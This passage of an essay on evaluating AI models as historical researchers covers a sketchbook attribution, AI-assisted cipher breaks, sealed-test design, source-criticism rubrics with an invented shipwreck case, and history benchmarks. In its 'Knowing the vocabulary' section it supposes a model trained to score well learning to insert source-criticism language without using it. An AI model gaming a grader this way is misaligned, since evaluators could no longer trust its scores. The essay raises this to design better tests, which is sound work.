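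The handwriting is the best protection against mistaking a companion for the artist, but nobody has checked it blind. Humphries made the comparison himself, knowing which answer he hoped for. GeekWeek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026) reports that he found the two hands identical but said he was no handwriting expert. The captions are short, but the writing is unusual, with capitals that run forward under the line and long-tailed d's that curl back over the word.

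A blind comparison would be easy to arrange. Someone could mix a page of Chabot's diary with pages by five other travelers of the period, ideally including McGillivray, and remove the names and dates. A specialist would say which page, if any, matches the captions. A specialist who guessed would be right at most one time in six, and two guessing separately would both be right at most one time in 36.

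Even without this test, it is hard to think of a likely alternative to Chabot. A companion would need to have had very similar handwriting and drawn the same view of the fort, yet left no trace in the sources that Humphries or the model found.

### Two people with the same answer

After Humphries published his account in November 2026, he heard from Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot as the artist two years earlier while working on a museum exhibit that people could see only in person. Zettek had also later found the diary. They had not published their findings or posted them online, and Humphries wrote his December post partly to give them credit.

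The match is strong evidence that the model hadn't simply talked Humphries into an answer, because two professionals had reached the same name without its help. It is weaker evidence that Chabot was the artist. Humphries describes the two research processes as remarkably similar, and if both relied on much the same documents, a gap in those documents could have misled both. They also both started from the Fort St. Joseph drawing. Humphries had sent Parks Canada a copy in January 2023, and a historian at the fort forwarded it that winter. But nobody in that correspondence knew the artist's name, so Humphries couldn't have passed it on.

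The match also corrects Humphries's claim in November that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did, since two people already had. He took a more moderate position in a later interview with *Business Insider*. 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a Chinese summary of that interview, reports him as saying that people could do the same investigation, but that checking hundreds of names would take more years than most would want to spend.

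Some historians had also pointed out that people could do the work. Humphries responds to readers who doubted that the task was typical by saying that Zettek is a professional historian who was trying to solve this problem as part of his job. This shows that the task was real and not invented for a model, but it doesn't show how much of the profession's work resembles it. The newly found diary has about 162 pages on life in Canada and the fur trade, and deciding what they mean for the history of either is a much more open-ended task.

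The time that passed while Zettek and Patterson prepared an exhibit is also not comparable with the model's 22 minutes of uninterrupted computation. Still, the model was clearly very fast. Even if ordering and reading the diary took Humphries several weeks, the model had saved him most of the search.

### Could the answer have leaked?

A leak would greatly change what the case shows about the model, though it would not affect whether Chabot made the drawings. Zettek and Patterson's silence online rules out the most obvious route for a leak, but a visitor to the exhibit could have photographed a label and posted it.

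The model's path through Frobisher's diary and Reboul's footnote is enough to explain its answer without a leak. Humphries also ran the problem on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but missed the diary. Models from two companies reached the same name, which suggests that it can be inferred from the public sources, although both could have found the answer on the same stray web page.

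A tester could narrow this down by searching the model's logs for any page that links Chabot with the sketchbook, or by asking GPT-6.2 Astra the question with web access turned off. If it named Chabot immediately, there would be a serious possibility that it had remembered the answer. If it couldn't, it probably needed the documents it found. Neither test would work cleanly on later models, because the answer has now been in the news in several languages.

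The comparison with Fable 5.2 also shows the value of asking a model for a way to check its answer. Fable's answer was right, but someone with only that answer would have had a plausible name and would not have known that a diary existed.

### Decipherment and the unicity distance

A decipherment can be tested on the parts of the text that the solver didn't use to find the key. If the solver found the key by guessing a few words, the key must also produce a sensible reading of the rest of the text.

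The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how long a message needs to be for this to settle the matter. His unicity distance is the length at which only one key is likely to give readable text:

unicity distance = log₂(number of keys) / redundancy per letter

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout the message. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ways to arrange the alphabet, or about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 88, so specifying a key takes about 88 bits, or yes-or-no choices.

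Redundancy measures how predictable a language is. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters before it often make it easy to predict, as q does with u. The difference is about 3.2 bits per letter, so each extra letter of ciphertext cuts the number of wrong keys that still produce plausible English by a factor of about nine. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

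| Letters of ciphertext | Wrong keys expected to give plausible English |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | About 22 million |
| 28 | About 0.4 |
| 40 | About one in a trillion |

Fluency is therefore almost no evidence that a solution to a 10-letter cipher is right, but it makes a solution to a 40-letter one nearly certain. The calculation assumes that the solver follows the cipher's rules exactly. Someone who may also correct spellings, skip letters or switch languages has in effect many more keys to choose from, and needs a longer message before a fluent solution is good evidence. Many amateur solutions of famous ciphers fail for this reason.

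### The 1941 Enigma message

German forces used the Enigma machine to encrypt radio messages in the Second World War. IT之家's *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026) puts the number of possible daily settings at about 159 quintillion, or 67 bits. If German is about as redundant as English, around 21 letters should be enough to identify one setting.

Since 2005, codebreakers had failed to break an 82-letter German Army message from July 10, 1941, which they call MVUEH. In September 2026 Carter Leffer, who works at Bloomberg, asked GPT-6 Astra to try the unbroken messages on Crypto Cellar Research, a website about historical ciphers. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) recounts that the model chose this message itself. Its hypothesis was that the text resembled that of another message from the same day, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. That message contained the place name Rosenow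 twice in a row.

The model used ROSENOWROSENOW as a crib, a guess at part of the original text. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the model could rule out any position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext. For the remaining positions, it wrote software to find settings that would produce the crib from the ciphertext.

Finding such a setting proves little, because by a rough calculation about 170 wrong settings would also produce those 14 letters somewhere in the message by chance. The other 68 letters, which had played no part in the guess, were a much better test. They came out as a coherent German request for a route of march and an immediate reply by radio.

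The message header provides a further check. According to *MVUEH*, a case study of the break, the operator sent the groups GTA and KCI before the message. With the recovered key, a machine started at GTA turns KCI into RWD, the starting position that decrypts the message.

Weierud, a historian of cryptology who had long worked on these messages, was asked to validate the result and found it immediately clear that the key and text were correct. Some details remain uncertain, including the sender's signature, which the case study tentatively reads as Waschbusch. The existing transcription of the ciphertext also had several errors. But 82 letters are more than enough to identify the key despite such errors. Even a solver free to change any five letters would need only about 36 letters to identify it.

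Establishing what the model knew when it started is harder. In July 2026 researchers had found several collections of radio messages, some enciphered and some in plain text, in the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. Astra cited two of the archive's file numbers. Weierud, whom Breen quotes, confirmed the numbers but said the files were not on the Crypto Cellar website. The model mentioned a private collection, and Weierud could not tell whether the model had accessed the archive's digitized holdings or found the files elsewhere.

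If those files included a plain-text copy of this message, the model may have had much more help than a place name, but Weierud's account gives no sign of that. It seems more likely that the model benefited from a second copy of the encrypted text, which would let a solver correct errors that may have defeated earlier attempts. The case study worked from the sender's handwritten copy, whose reference number has the prefix that Weierud uses for one of the new collections.

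The new files had already helped with at least one other message. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* lists one from August 1941 that no one broke until July 14, 2026, after related messages were found in the Bundesarchiv. So the archive finds may partly explain Astra's success. Someone could estimate how much they contributed by giving the model only the old transcription and giving experienced codebreakers the sender's copy.

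### Other ciphers solved in the fall of 2026

MVUEH was one of several old ciphers that people solved with AI that fall. Kurfürst (2026) reports in *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války* that Claude Opus 5 broke another Enigma message in the same week.

GPT-6 Astra also solved a German radio message from the First World War that was on a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. The Germans had encrypted it with a system called ADFGVX. In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, prinz (2026) explains that a keyword first determines how the alphabet and the ten digits fill a six-by-six grid. The letters A, D, F, G, V and X label the rows and columns, so each character becomes a pair of those letters. For example, with the keyword HOUSE, H becomes AA and B becomes DA.

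The model found the solution with a historical keyword, so an accidental match is less likely than if it had been free to try any arrangement. When a solver tries only 100 known keywords, the choice of key carries less than seven bits of information, so a few readable words are enough to make a chance match unlikely.

Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) also reports that the decoded message matched naval records from 1918. A wrong key would hardly ever produce a readable message about a real naval movement. But the model did both the decoding and the matching, so a naval historian should check the records separately.

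### A book that may contain no message

The unicity distance can't help test a claim that there is nothing to decipher, such as Astra's verdict that John Dee's *Liber Loagaeth* is nonsense. Dee and his associate Edward Kelley claimed to have received the book in the language of angels.

A failed search for a code is evidence only against the codes the model tried. Some systems would defeat any such search. For example, if the writer used a random key as long as the message, a solver can find a key that turns the text into any message of the same length, so the unicity distance is infinite. Kelley is very unlikely to have done this, but statistics alone can't rule it out.

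Breen finds the verdict reasonable because Kelley was "pretty clearly a charlatan". The model also made a more testable claim, that Kelley grew lazier after a particular date and repeated himself more. It reached this conclusion by comparing how often characters repeated in the text against Dee's diary. The pattern would make sense if Kelley was improvising.

The strength of this evidence depends on when the model read the diary. If it read the diary first, it could have searched the text for a change near a promising date. A better test would give a fresh model only the text and ask it to mark where the repetition increases. Someone else would then compare that point with the diary. A tester could also collect pages of nonsense improvised by volunteers, encipher some real texts from the period, and see whether the model can tell the two kinds apart without labels. A high score would make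 its verdict on Dee's book more believable but wouldn't prove it.

### Notes in a Nuremberg Chronicle

Other published solutions have had less outside checking than the Enigma break. One surviving leaf of the *Nuremberg Chronicle*, an illustrated history of the world printed in 1493, has four small circles in which an early reader wrote abbreviated Latin and Roman numerals. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini 3.0 Pro helps solve longstanding mystery in the Nuremberg Chronicle* (2026) describes how the GDELT Project gave images of the leaf to Gemini and asked what the notes meant.

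According to Gemini, the reader was trying to work out when Abraham was born. The Greek and Hebrew versions of the Old Testament imply different numbers of years since the Creation, and on this interpretation the notes are an attempt to reconcile them. This is plausible, since the reader had reason to care about the date and the printed page gives related figures.

SiliconANGLE says that the interpretation is internally consistent and agrees with known medieval methods. But its account relies on the GDELT Project, which ran the experiment, and names no outside specialist who checked the reading. It also says that scholars had puzzled over the notes for centuries, but it names none of them. The sketchbook shows that an answer can easily exist without being online, so a first step would be to ask the leaf's owner and specialists in early printed books whether anyone had already read the notes.

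The article also acknowledges that Gemini misread a few numbers by small margins. Small errors matter in a note about chronology because, within a single system, the years from the Creation to Abraham and from Abraham to Christ should add up to the same total wherever they appear. If Gemini's reading still seemed to fit when some numbers were wrong, it fit less closely than it appeared to.

Two fairly simple tests would help. A specialist in the handwriting of the period could transcribe the circles without seeing Gemini's version. Someone could also show a model only three of the circles and ask it to predict the numbers in the fourth. If the notes are a calculation, those three circles should constrain the numbers in the fourth, whereas a vague theory about biblical dates would not predict them.

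### Successes without the failures

People publicized all of these cases because the model got something right. If a model can solve one in ten hard historical questions, a tester who tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success. A post about that success may look much the same as one about a model that solves nearly every question.

Humphries avoided the worst form of this problem by choosing the sketchbook before he knew how the model would do. He also reports that two earlier models did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra at correcting the Albany daybook. But he hasn't published a count of the open historical questions he tried, and neither has anyone else with early access. A failed attribution gives them little to write about, especially when the answer remains unknown.

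Codebreakers are closer to being able to measure a model's success rate. Crypto Cellar Research has posted sets of unbroken messages and adds the keys as people recover them. A tester could run a model on every unbroken message, with the same time limit for each, and report how many it solves. Astra instead looked over the messages and picked the most promising. That was a sensible way to break one message, but it doesn't tell us how the model would do on the rest.

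### A sealed test

Historians could create a similar pool of questions from answers they have found but not yet released. Danziger (2025), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery*, came close to this by asking ChatGPT about the origins of Florence's baptistery after years of research had led to an answer. But Danziger had published that answer the year before, so it might have reached the model through its training data or a web search. Zettek and Patterson's identification of Chabot would have been nearly ideal for a sealed test if someone had known to ask for it.

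Many historians hold a find of this kind for a year or more between visiting an archive and publishing. They could give the question, the answer and the evidence to a librarian or journal editor for safekeeping. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would no longer match the file if anyone changed its contents. The historian should confirm that the sources open to the model contain some route to the answer. The question pool should also include a few with no such route, where the right response is to say that the evidence is insufficient.

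Before anyone opens the sealed answer or orders an unread document, the model has to commit itself. For the sketchbook, a registered prediction could have read:

- Chabot made the drawings, with a stated probability;
- the diary places Chabot at Chaudière Falls on or about June 8 and at Fort St. Joseph later that month;
- the handwriting matches the captions in a blind comparison;
- the attribution fails if the diary puts Chabot somewhere else on any of the three dated days.

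A prediction that the diary "will shed light on the journey" would be useless because almost any diary would satisfy it. It would also help to have a historian who doesn't know the answer register predictions from the same public sources. If the historian expects the same entries without accepting the attribution, finding them is weak evidence of who made the drawings.

The organizers should fix the list of questions and the number of runs before starting, and report every run, including those that crash or exceed the time limit. They should keep the search logs and check them for leaks. If a document is lost or closed, the prediction remains unresolved. Counting it as a success or leaving it out of the report would distort the result.

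With 40 sealed questions and 12 correct answers, the success rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. That range is wide, but it would be a better estimate than any number of individual success stories could provide. The model's registered probabilities are also useful. If it gave 90% to ten answers and only five were right, historians would know to order the microfilm and check the name before accepting it.

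## Turning source criticism into scoring criteria

Many archival questions have no withheld answer or unseen document to check a model's conclusion against. A tester can still judge how the model handled the documents it had, because historians largely agree on how to treat a source even when they disagree about what happened.

### What historians ask about a document

Historians usually divide source criticism into two parts. In the first, external criticism, they work out whether a document is genuine, who wrote it and when, and how the text came down to us. Handwriting alone can sometimes rule out an author. The theologian Bonaventure was born in the 13th century, so a poem that survives in an 11th-century hand can't be his. The writer's vocabulary and the latest event mentioned can also expose a false date.

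In internal criticism, historians decide how far to believe what a document says. They consider what its author could know, what she wanted, and what she had reason to leave out. Sand teaches Setsuko's diary this way. Setsuko wrote her entry on Saipan as school homework, more than a month after the battle. Her information came from a Japanese newspaper's version of American press reports. She ended by hoping to be as strong as the women who had died there, which Sand thinks must have pleased a patriotic teacher. The entry is poor evidence of what happened on Saipan but very good evidence of what a Japanese schoolgirl could read about it and felt she should write.

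Historians also need to know whether their witnesses are independent. The diary and the newspaper agree about Saipan, but the diary adds no support because Setsuko got the story from the newspaper. Shared mistakes are often the best sign of copying, since two people rarely make the same odd error separately. Very close agreement is also suspicious, because two people who saw the same event normally notice different things. A few points in common between otherwise different accounts are therefore better evidence than a perfect match.

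An argument from silence says that if a source doesn't mention an event, that is evidence the event didn't happen. This works only if the source's author would have known about the event and recorded it, and if the record survives complete. A missing name is strong evidence in a full list of a town's taxpayers but almost no evidence in a bundle of letters.

The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) adds duties that apply to the finished argument. Historians shouldn't omit evidence against their own interpretation, and they should care as much about defining the limits of an argument as about winning it.

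### Eight historians and eight students

The best-known study of how people apply these standards is small. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud while reading about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution in 1775. The eight texts included eyewitness accounts, a newspaper article, a school textbook passage and a novel excerpt. The readers also ranked the texts by how much they trusted them.

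Three of the habits that researchers look for in such studies have names. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, a partial replication, define them roughly as follows:

- sourcing: considering who wrote a document and how it came to exist, before reading the rest;
- corroboration: comparing accounts to see where they agree and disagree;
- contextualization: placing a document and its events in their time and place to understand them better.

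Wineburg's historians looked at the source first 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, while one of the best students ranked it first. The historians ranked it so low partly because its story of farmers who "stood their ground" contradicts the accounts from both sides.

The historians shared a habit of keeping track of which author each detail came from. One historian remembered reading about the colonists' battle formation, checked where the detail came from, found that it was the novel, and dropped it. A student who had distrusted the novel at first was relying on its details by the end. Knowing more facts about the Revolution doesn't explain this gap. Two of the students could identify more names and terms from the period than one of the historians, and a medievalist who got only a third of them right still read the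 documents much as the specialists did.

Models can fail in the same way as the students. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on the Polish high school exit exam in history. The models scored close to the maximum, but one of their two recurring faults was to reason from a source's content without analyzing the source itself.

Wineburg's measure doesn't transfer directly to models, though. A model receives the text and the author's name together, so a tester can't observe which it processes first and can only check whether the author's name affects the answer.

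### From standards to criteria

"Evaluates sources critically" is a poor criterion because two scorers could reasonably disagree about whether the same answer meets it. A usable criterion describes something a scorer can point to in the text.

| Standard | What a scorer looks for |
|---|---|
| Authenticity and date | A reason, drawn from the document or its history, for accepting or doubting the stated date |
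| Authorship and transmission | Who wrote the text and whether it is an original or a copy, or a statement that this is unknown |
| What the author could know | A distinction between what the author saw and what the author heard or read |
| What the author wanted | A specific interest, linked to the statement it may have affected |
| Independence | Little or no extra weight for an account that repeats another |
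| Silence | A reason to expect the author to have mentioned the missing fact |
| Contrary evidence and limits | The best evidence against the conclusion, and what the documents leave open |

A witness is rarely unreliable about everything, so it matters which statements the witness's interests could have affected. A merchant who lies about his debts may still give the right date for a storm.

### A wreck in three documents

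Suppose a tester gives a model three invented documents about a sloop that ran aground off Rhode Island in 1762 and asks what happened to its cargo of sugar:

- a letter of March 3 from the captain to the sloop's owner, blaming a gale on "Tuesday, March 1" for the loss of all 40 hogsheads;
- a Boston newspaper report of March 15, which gives the same facts in the same order and also has "Tuesday, March 1";
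- a sailor's sworn statement from May, in a suit against the captain for beating him, that the sloop ran aground in calm weather on "Monday, March 1", after the captain had sold half the sugar in Newport.

March 1, 1762 was a Monday. The shared mistake suggests that the newspaper got its story from the captain's letter, or that both go back to another account by the captain, which in either case would make him the only source for the gale.

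A strong answer might read:

> The newspaper report adds nothing to the captain's letter. Both call March 1 a Tuesday when it was a Monday, so they probably share a source. That leaves the captain's word against the sailor's. The captain had to answer to the owner for the sugar, which gave him a reason to invent a gale. The sailor was suing him and had a reason to make him look dishonest. They agree that the sloop ran aground on March 1, but the weather and the fate of the sugar remain uncertain. Another ship's log could show the weather, and Newport merchants' account books might show a sale.

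A weak one might read:

> A critical analysis of provenance, context and reliability favors the gale. Two contemporary sources, one private and one public, independently corroborate it. The sailor's testimony is later and clearly biased, because he was suing the captain. Although no source is perfectly objective, the evidence strongly suggests that the storm destroyed the whole cargo.

| Criterion | Strong | Weak |
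|---|---|---|
| Dependence: says that the letter and the report probably share a source | 1 | 0 |
| Dependence: cites the shared weekday or the matching details | 1 | 0 |
| Dependence: gives the report little or no extra weight in the conclusion | 1 | 0 |
| Motive: explains why the captain might invent a gale | 1 | 0 |
| Motive: explains why the sailor might contradict him | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown: leaves the weather and the sugar undecided | 1 | 0 |
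| Unknown: names a record that could help | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 1 |

Noticing the copying and allowing for it in the conclusion need separate points. An answer could mention the shared weekday and still conclude that two accounts outweigh one. It would earn two of the three points for dependence, and the missing point would show where it went wrong. Reporting separate scores for dependence, motive and unknowns alongside the total helps for the same reason.

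The weak answer's one point for motive is fair, but its reasoning is one-sided. It dismisses the sailor because of his lawsuit and never considers what the captain stood to lose. A motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that a statement is false.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Criteria like these could reward answers that use the language of source criticism without practicing it. The weak answer is full of that language, and a careless scorer might give it several more points. A model trained to score well could learn to add a sentence about motive to every answer, whether or not the motive affected its conclusion.

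People do this too. The seven teachers in Cowgill and Waring's study considered a document's source before reading the text on only three occasions. On one of them, a teacher noticed that the author was a lieutenant, said "That makes sense", and read on without using the fact. By contrast, a student who had taken a British officer for a colonist changed his reading when he reached the citation at the end and saw who the author was. The study's definition of sourcing excluded this because he had read the text first.

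A deeper version of the objection is that much of a historian's judgment is tacit, so nobody could list it in advance. In Wineburg's study, historians read a letter about Lexington that the colonists had sent to Benjamin Franklin in London, for circulation in Parliament. It described Massachusetts as "refusing with her sister colonies" to submit. One historian, who knew how hard it had been to unite the colonies, read this partly as an appeal to the other colonies, who would also see the letter. The reading is persuasive, but a tester who hadn't thought of it would not have written a criterion for it.

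Expert readings can also be wrong. Another historian saw the word "peasants" in the diary of Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, and inferred that Stiles looked down on the colonists. Wineburg points out that the word could simply have meant people who worked the land. A scorer should therefore give credit for considering what Stiles thought of the colonists, without requiring a particular conclusion.

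### Changing the evidence

The best way to address the worry about vocabulary is to change the documents and see whether the model's conclusion changes too. The altered ledgers described earlier test arithmetic this way. For the wreck, a tester could ask the model for the probability that there was a gale, and its reasons, after showing it each version of the documents.

| Change to the documents | What should happen |
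|---|---|
| Name a passenger with nothing at stake as the letter's author | The probability of a gale rises |
| Remove the date of the letter and of the newspaper | The model is less sure which came first, but the probability hardly changes |
| Withhold the newspaper report | The probability hardly changes |
| Withhold the sailor's statement | The probability rises, but the model notes that it now depends on one interested witness |
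| Add a second passenger's letter, dated 1762, that describes the gale and mentions the Stamp Act of 1765 | The model rejects the letter as a forgery or misdated, and the probability hardly changes |
| Change the sloop's name | Nothing changes |

Withholding the newspaper report is the cleanest test of whether the model treats it as a copy. A model could explain the shared weekday perfectly, but if its estimate still fell from 75% to 55% without the report, that would show it had been counting the report as separate evidence.

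The forged letter needs a control, the same letter without the mention of the Stamp Act. The control should raise the model's estimate of the probability of a gale. A model that rejects both letters may just reject any new evidence, and one that accepts both has missed the anachronism. The forgery should also support the account the model already favors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models more readily adopt an outside error when it matches an answer they already rate as plausible, so an outlandish forgery would be too easy a test.

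A pair of documents can also test how a model interprets a source's silence. If a harbor pilot's daily weather log is complete and records no gale on March 1, the model should sharply lower its probability that there was one. If the pages for that week are missing, the log shouldn't change the model's estimate.

Each version needs a fresh session and several runs, because answers vary. Changing the sloop's name, which should not affect the answer, shows how much the probability moves without a relevant change in the evidence. Testers should shuffle the document order, since a document's position can affect how much weight a model gives it. Before seeing any answers, historians should also write down which way they expect each change to move the probability.

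### What models have done so far

Several studies from 2026 have made changes of this kind, though with news claims and artificial problems instead of archival documents. The results on source reliability are fairly encouraging. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a false claim the same and varied only how often its source had supposedly been right before. Models followed the claim more often as the stated accuracy rose, as they should, but they took the source's record on trust. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms where the evidence came from, which would benefit a forger who puts a respectable name on a letter.

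The results on copying are more mixed. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had to rely almost entirely on the reports. The table shows the share of these claims that each model judged true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
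| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded, from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

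By historians' standards, three copies of a report should persuade about as much as one. Llama 3.2 and phi4 failed this standard badly, and the note about the wire story made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with identical copies. The share of claims it accepted rose from 64% to 76%, which could easily be chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and a medieval chronicler who borrowed a story would often have reworded it.

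Gemini 2.5 Pro also overcorrected. It marked 64% of the claims true when given one report, but none when given three copies and a note that they were all the same story, even though being copied doesn't make a report less likely to be true. Some of this drop comes from the format, which allowed only "true" or "false". When the researchers also allowed "unsure", the model chose it for 89% of the claims with a single report and for every claim with the note, which is much closer to what a historian would do.

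All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and two of them are small. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most of the models it covers discount exact repetitions heavily, so the Llama result may not be typical. Results on weighing real historical sources against each other are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), most models resolved conflicting records at rates between 2% and 12%.

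*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines conflicting documents that are equally plausible and differ only in their source. According to Metales and colleagues' summary of its results, models prefer institutional sources, but repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse that preference. A tester could check for this reversal by adding more newspapers that reprint the captain's story.

### When one source deserves more than one vote

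Telling a model to count every source once isn't a complete solution, because many accounts are only partly dependent. Three clerks in one customs house might share a faulty scale but count the barrels separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial problems in which they could calculate the right answer exactly. Each report was correct 65% of the time, and the prompt explained how closely the errors of reports from one source were related. If the two possible answers start out equally likely, three agreeing reports from one source should have this effect:

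| Correlation between reports | Independent reports they are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

When the errors were separate, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without special instruction. When Shao and colleagues told them to count each source once, both followed the instruction in all 744 problems of this kind, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were separate but more accurate when the reports were pure copies.

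A scorer who checked only whether the models had followed the rule would have given Opus and Sol full marks, even though following it made their answers worse. The criterion for the wreck therefore asks for "little or no extra weight" rather than requiring the answer to treat the two accounts as one. If the newspaper had also interviewed a survivor, its report would deserve some weight of its own, and the expected result of withholding it would change. These problems also gave the models the correlation, while a historian has to estimate it from clues such as a wrong weekday.

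### What altered documents can't test

These tests can show that an author, a date or a copied passage affects a model's conclusion in the right direction. They are weaker evidence that the effect is the right size. Historians who agree that the captain's motive should lower confidence that there was a gale may disagree about whether to lower it by 10 points or 40, and real cases have no exact probability that would settle the disagreement.

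They also work only for changes whose effect a tester can predict, so they don't answer most of the objection about tacit judgment. A tester who hadn't noticed the appeal to the "sister colonies" wouldn't think to alter that phrase or write a criterion for it. And because the tester chooses the documents, a model can pass every version of the wreck case without showing that it would have looked for the sailor's statement in the court files.

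## Scoring with history benchmarks and rubrics

The wreck case tests one model on one small set of documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so testers can compare many models on hundreds of problems. The best models tested on the main history benchmarks scored 46%, 32% and 28%. These scores are not directly comparable because they measure quite different things, and all of them come from models that are about a year old or more.

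### Four choices about past societies

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), introduced a benchmark based on the Seshat Global History Databank, which records whether past societies had particular features, such as professional soldiers, and gives scholarly references. The benchmark covers 600 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a feature, and the model must choose from "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent".

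The best of the seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 46%, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, had 33.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on the four possible answers, so random guessing gives 25%. Plain accuracy can be misleading on a test like this. If "present" were correct for 60% of the questions, a model that always chose it would have 60% plain accuracy but only 25% balanced accuracy. AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a Stanford page with results for individual questions, lists GPT-4-Turbo's plain accuracy as 53%, just behind Llama-3.1-70B.

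A model can be marked wrong even when it is right about the past. If it answers "present" where Seshat has "inferred present", it may be right that the society had soldiers and wrong only about how direct the evidence is. Scores also depend on definitions, since someone has to decide what makes a soldier "professional" before a model can be right or wrong about it. Kwok (2026), in *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities*, argues that benchmarking in the humanities increasingly starts before any scoring, when researchers define the things they are measuring.

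HiST-LLM also tests only recall. Willison (2025) pointed this out when critics of Breen's early experiments assumed he was testing recall, although Breen had given the models the original documents. A model that can recall few facts about a society might still read its records well.

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, quoted Hauser as looking forward to testing newer models such as o3. AIMS Lab still lists only seven models, so the 46% shows where things stood in 2024.

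### Questions that models had already failed

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents HistBench, a benchmark of 414 questions designed to test the skills of historical research. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, wrote the questions, using materials in 29 languages, including manuscripts, inscriptions, maps and recordings. One question is how many vehicles and men the Chinese commander Duo You captured in an attack on the Xianyun. For 306 questions, the answer is a short text, such as a name, date or place. The other 108 are multiple choice with four options each, so guessing would get about 27 of them right, or 6.5% of the whole test.

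OpenAI's o3 with web search scored highest on a single attempt, at 32.4%. HistAgent, which Qiu and colleagues built by giving GPT-4o tools for reading handwriting, translating and searching scholarly literature, scored 27.5%. The ICML 2026 version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* revises this to 28.5%. HistAgent reached 36.5% when a question counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. The single-attempt score is more relevant to research, because a historian who gets two conflicting answers to an open question has no answer key to check them against.

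The scores are low partly because of how Qiu and colleagues chose the questions. They tested candidate questions on several models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and removed any that more than two models solved without the supporting materials. Suppose a model can solve 50 out of 100 candidate questions. If the filter removes 30 questions, 28 of which the model could solve, the model's score falls from 50% to 31% (22 out of 70). Filtering is a sensible way to keep a test from being too easy, but it means that o3's score of 32% isn't an estimate of how often it could answer a historian's questions. It also probably puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage.

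The difficulty levels also did not match o3's performance. It scored 18% on the "basic" questions, most of which research assistants wrote, and 43% on the "challenging" ones, most of which senior scholars wrote. The levels reflect what makes a question hard for people, such as a dead language, which may be much less of an obstacle for a model. The filter probably also removed many of the basic questions that really were easy.

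A model judge marked each answer right or wrong. For a sample of 100, the question writers then checked whether the sources were accurate and whether the reasoning supported the answer. This check is demanding, but the main text gives no figure for how often they overruled the judge.

### How a rubric score works

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* introduced ProHist-Bench in April 2026. All the benchmark's questions concern the examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. A question like "What were the characteristics of the imperial examinations in the Yuan dynasty?" has no short answer to match, so the benchmark scores answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. Six historians drafted 100 questions each, and the final benchmark has 400. Of these, 90 ask for a definition, 150 for facts and 120 for historical reasoning. The other 40 ask the model to write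 an essay as a candidate of the time. The historians wrote 10,891 criteria, or about 27 per question.

Simpler automatic measures barely distinguish between the models. On BERTScore, which estimates how similar an answer is to a reference answer, Llama 4 Scout scored 72.7 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.0, while their rubric scores were 2.7 and 26.7.

The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, with no partial credit. The score is then:

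score = 100 × (points earned − penalty points) / points available

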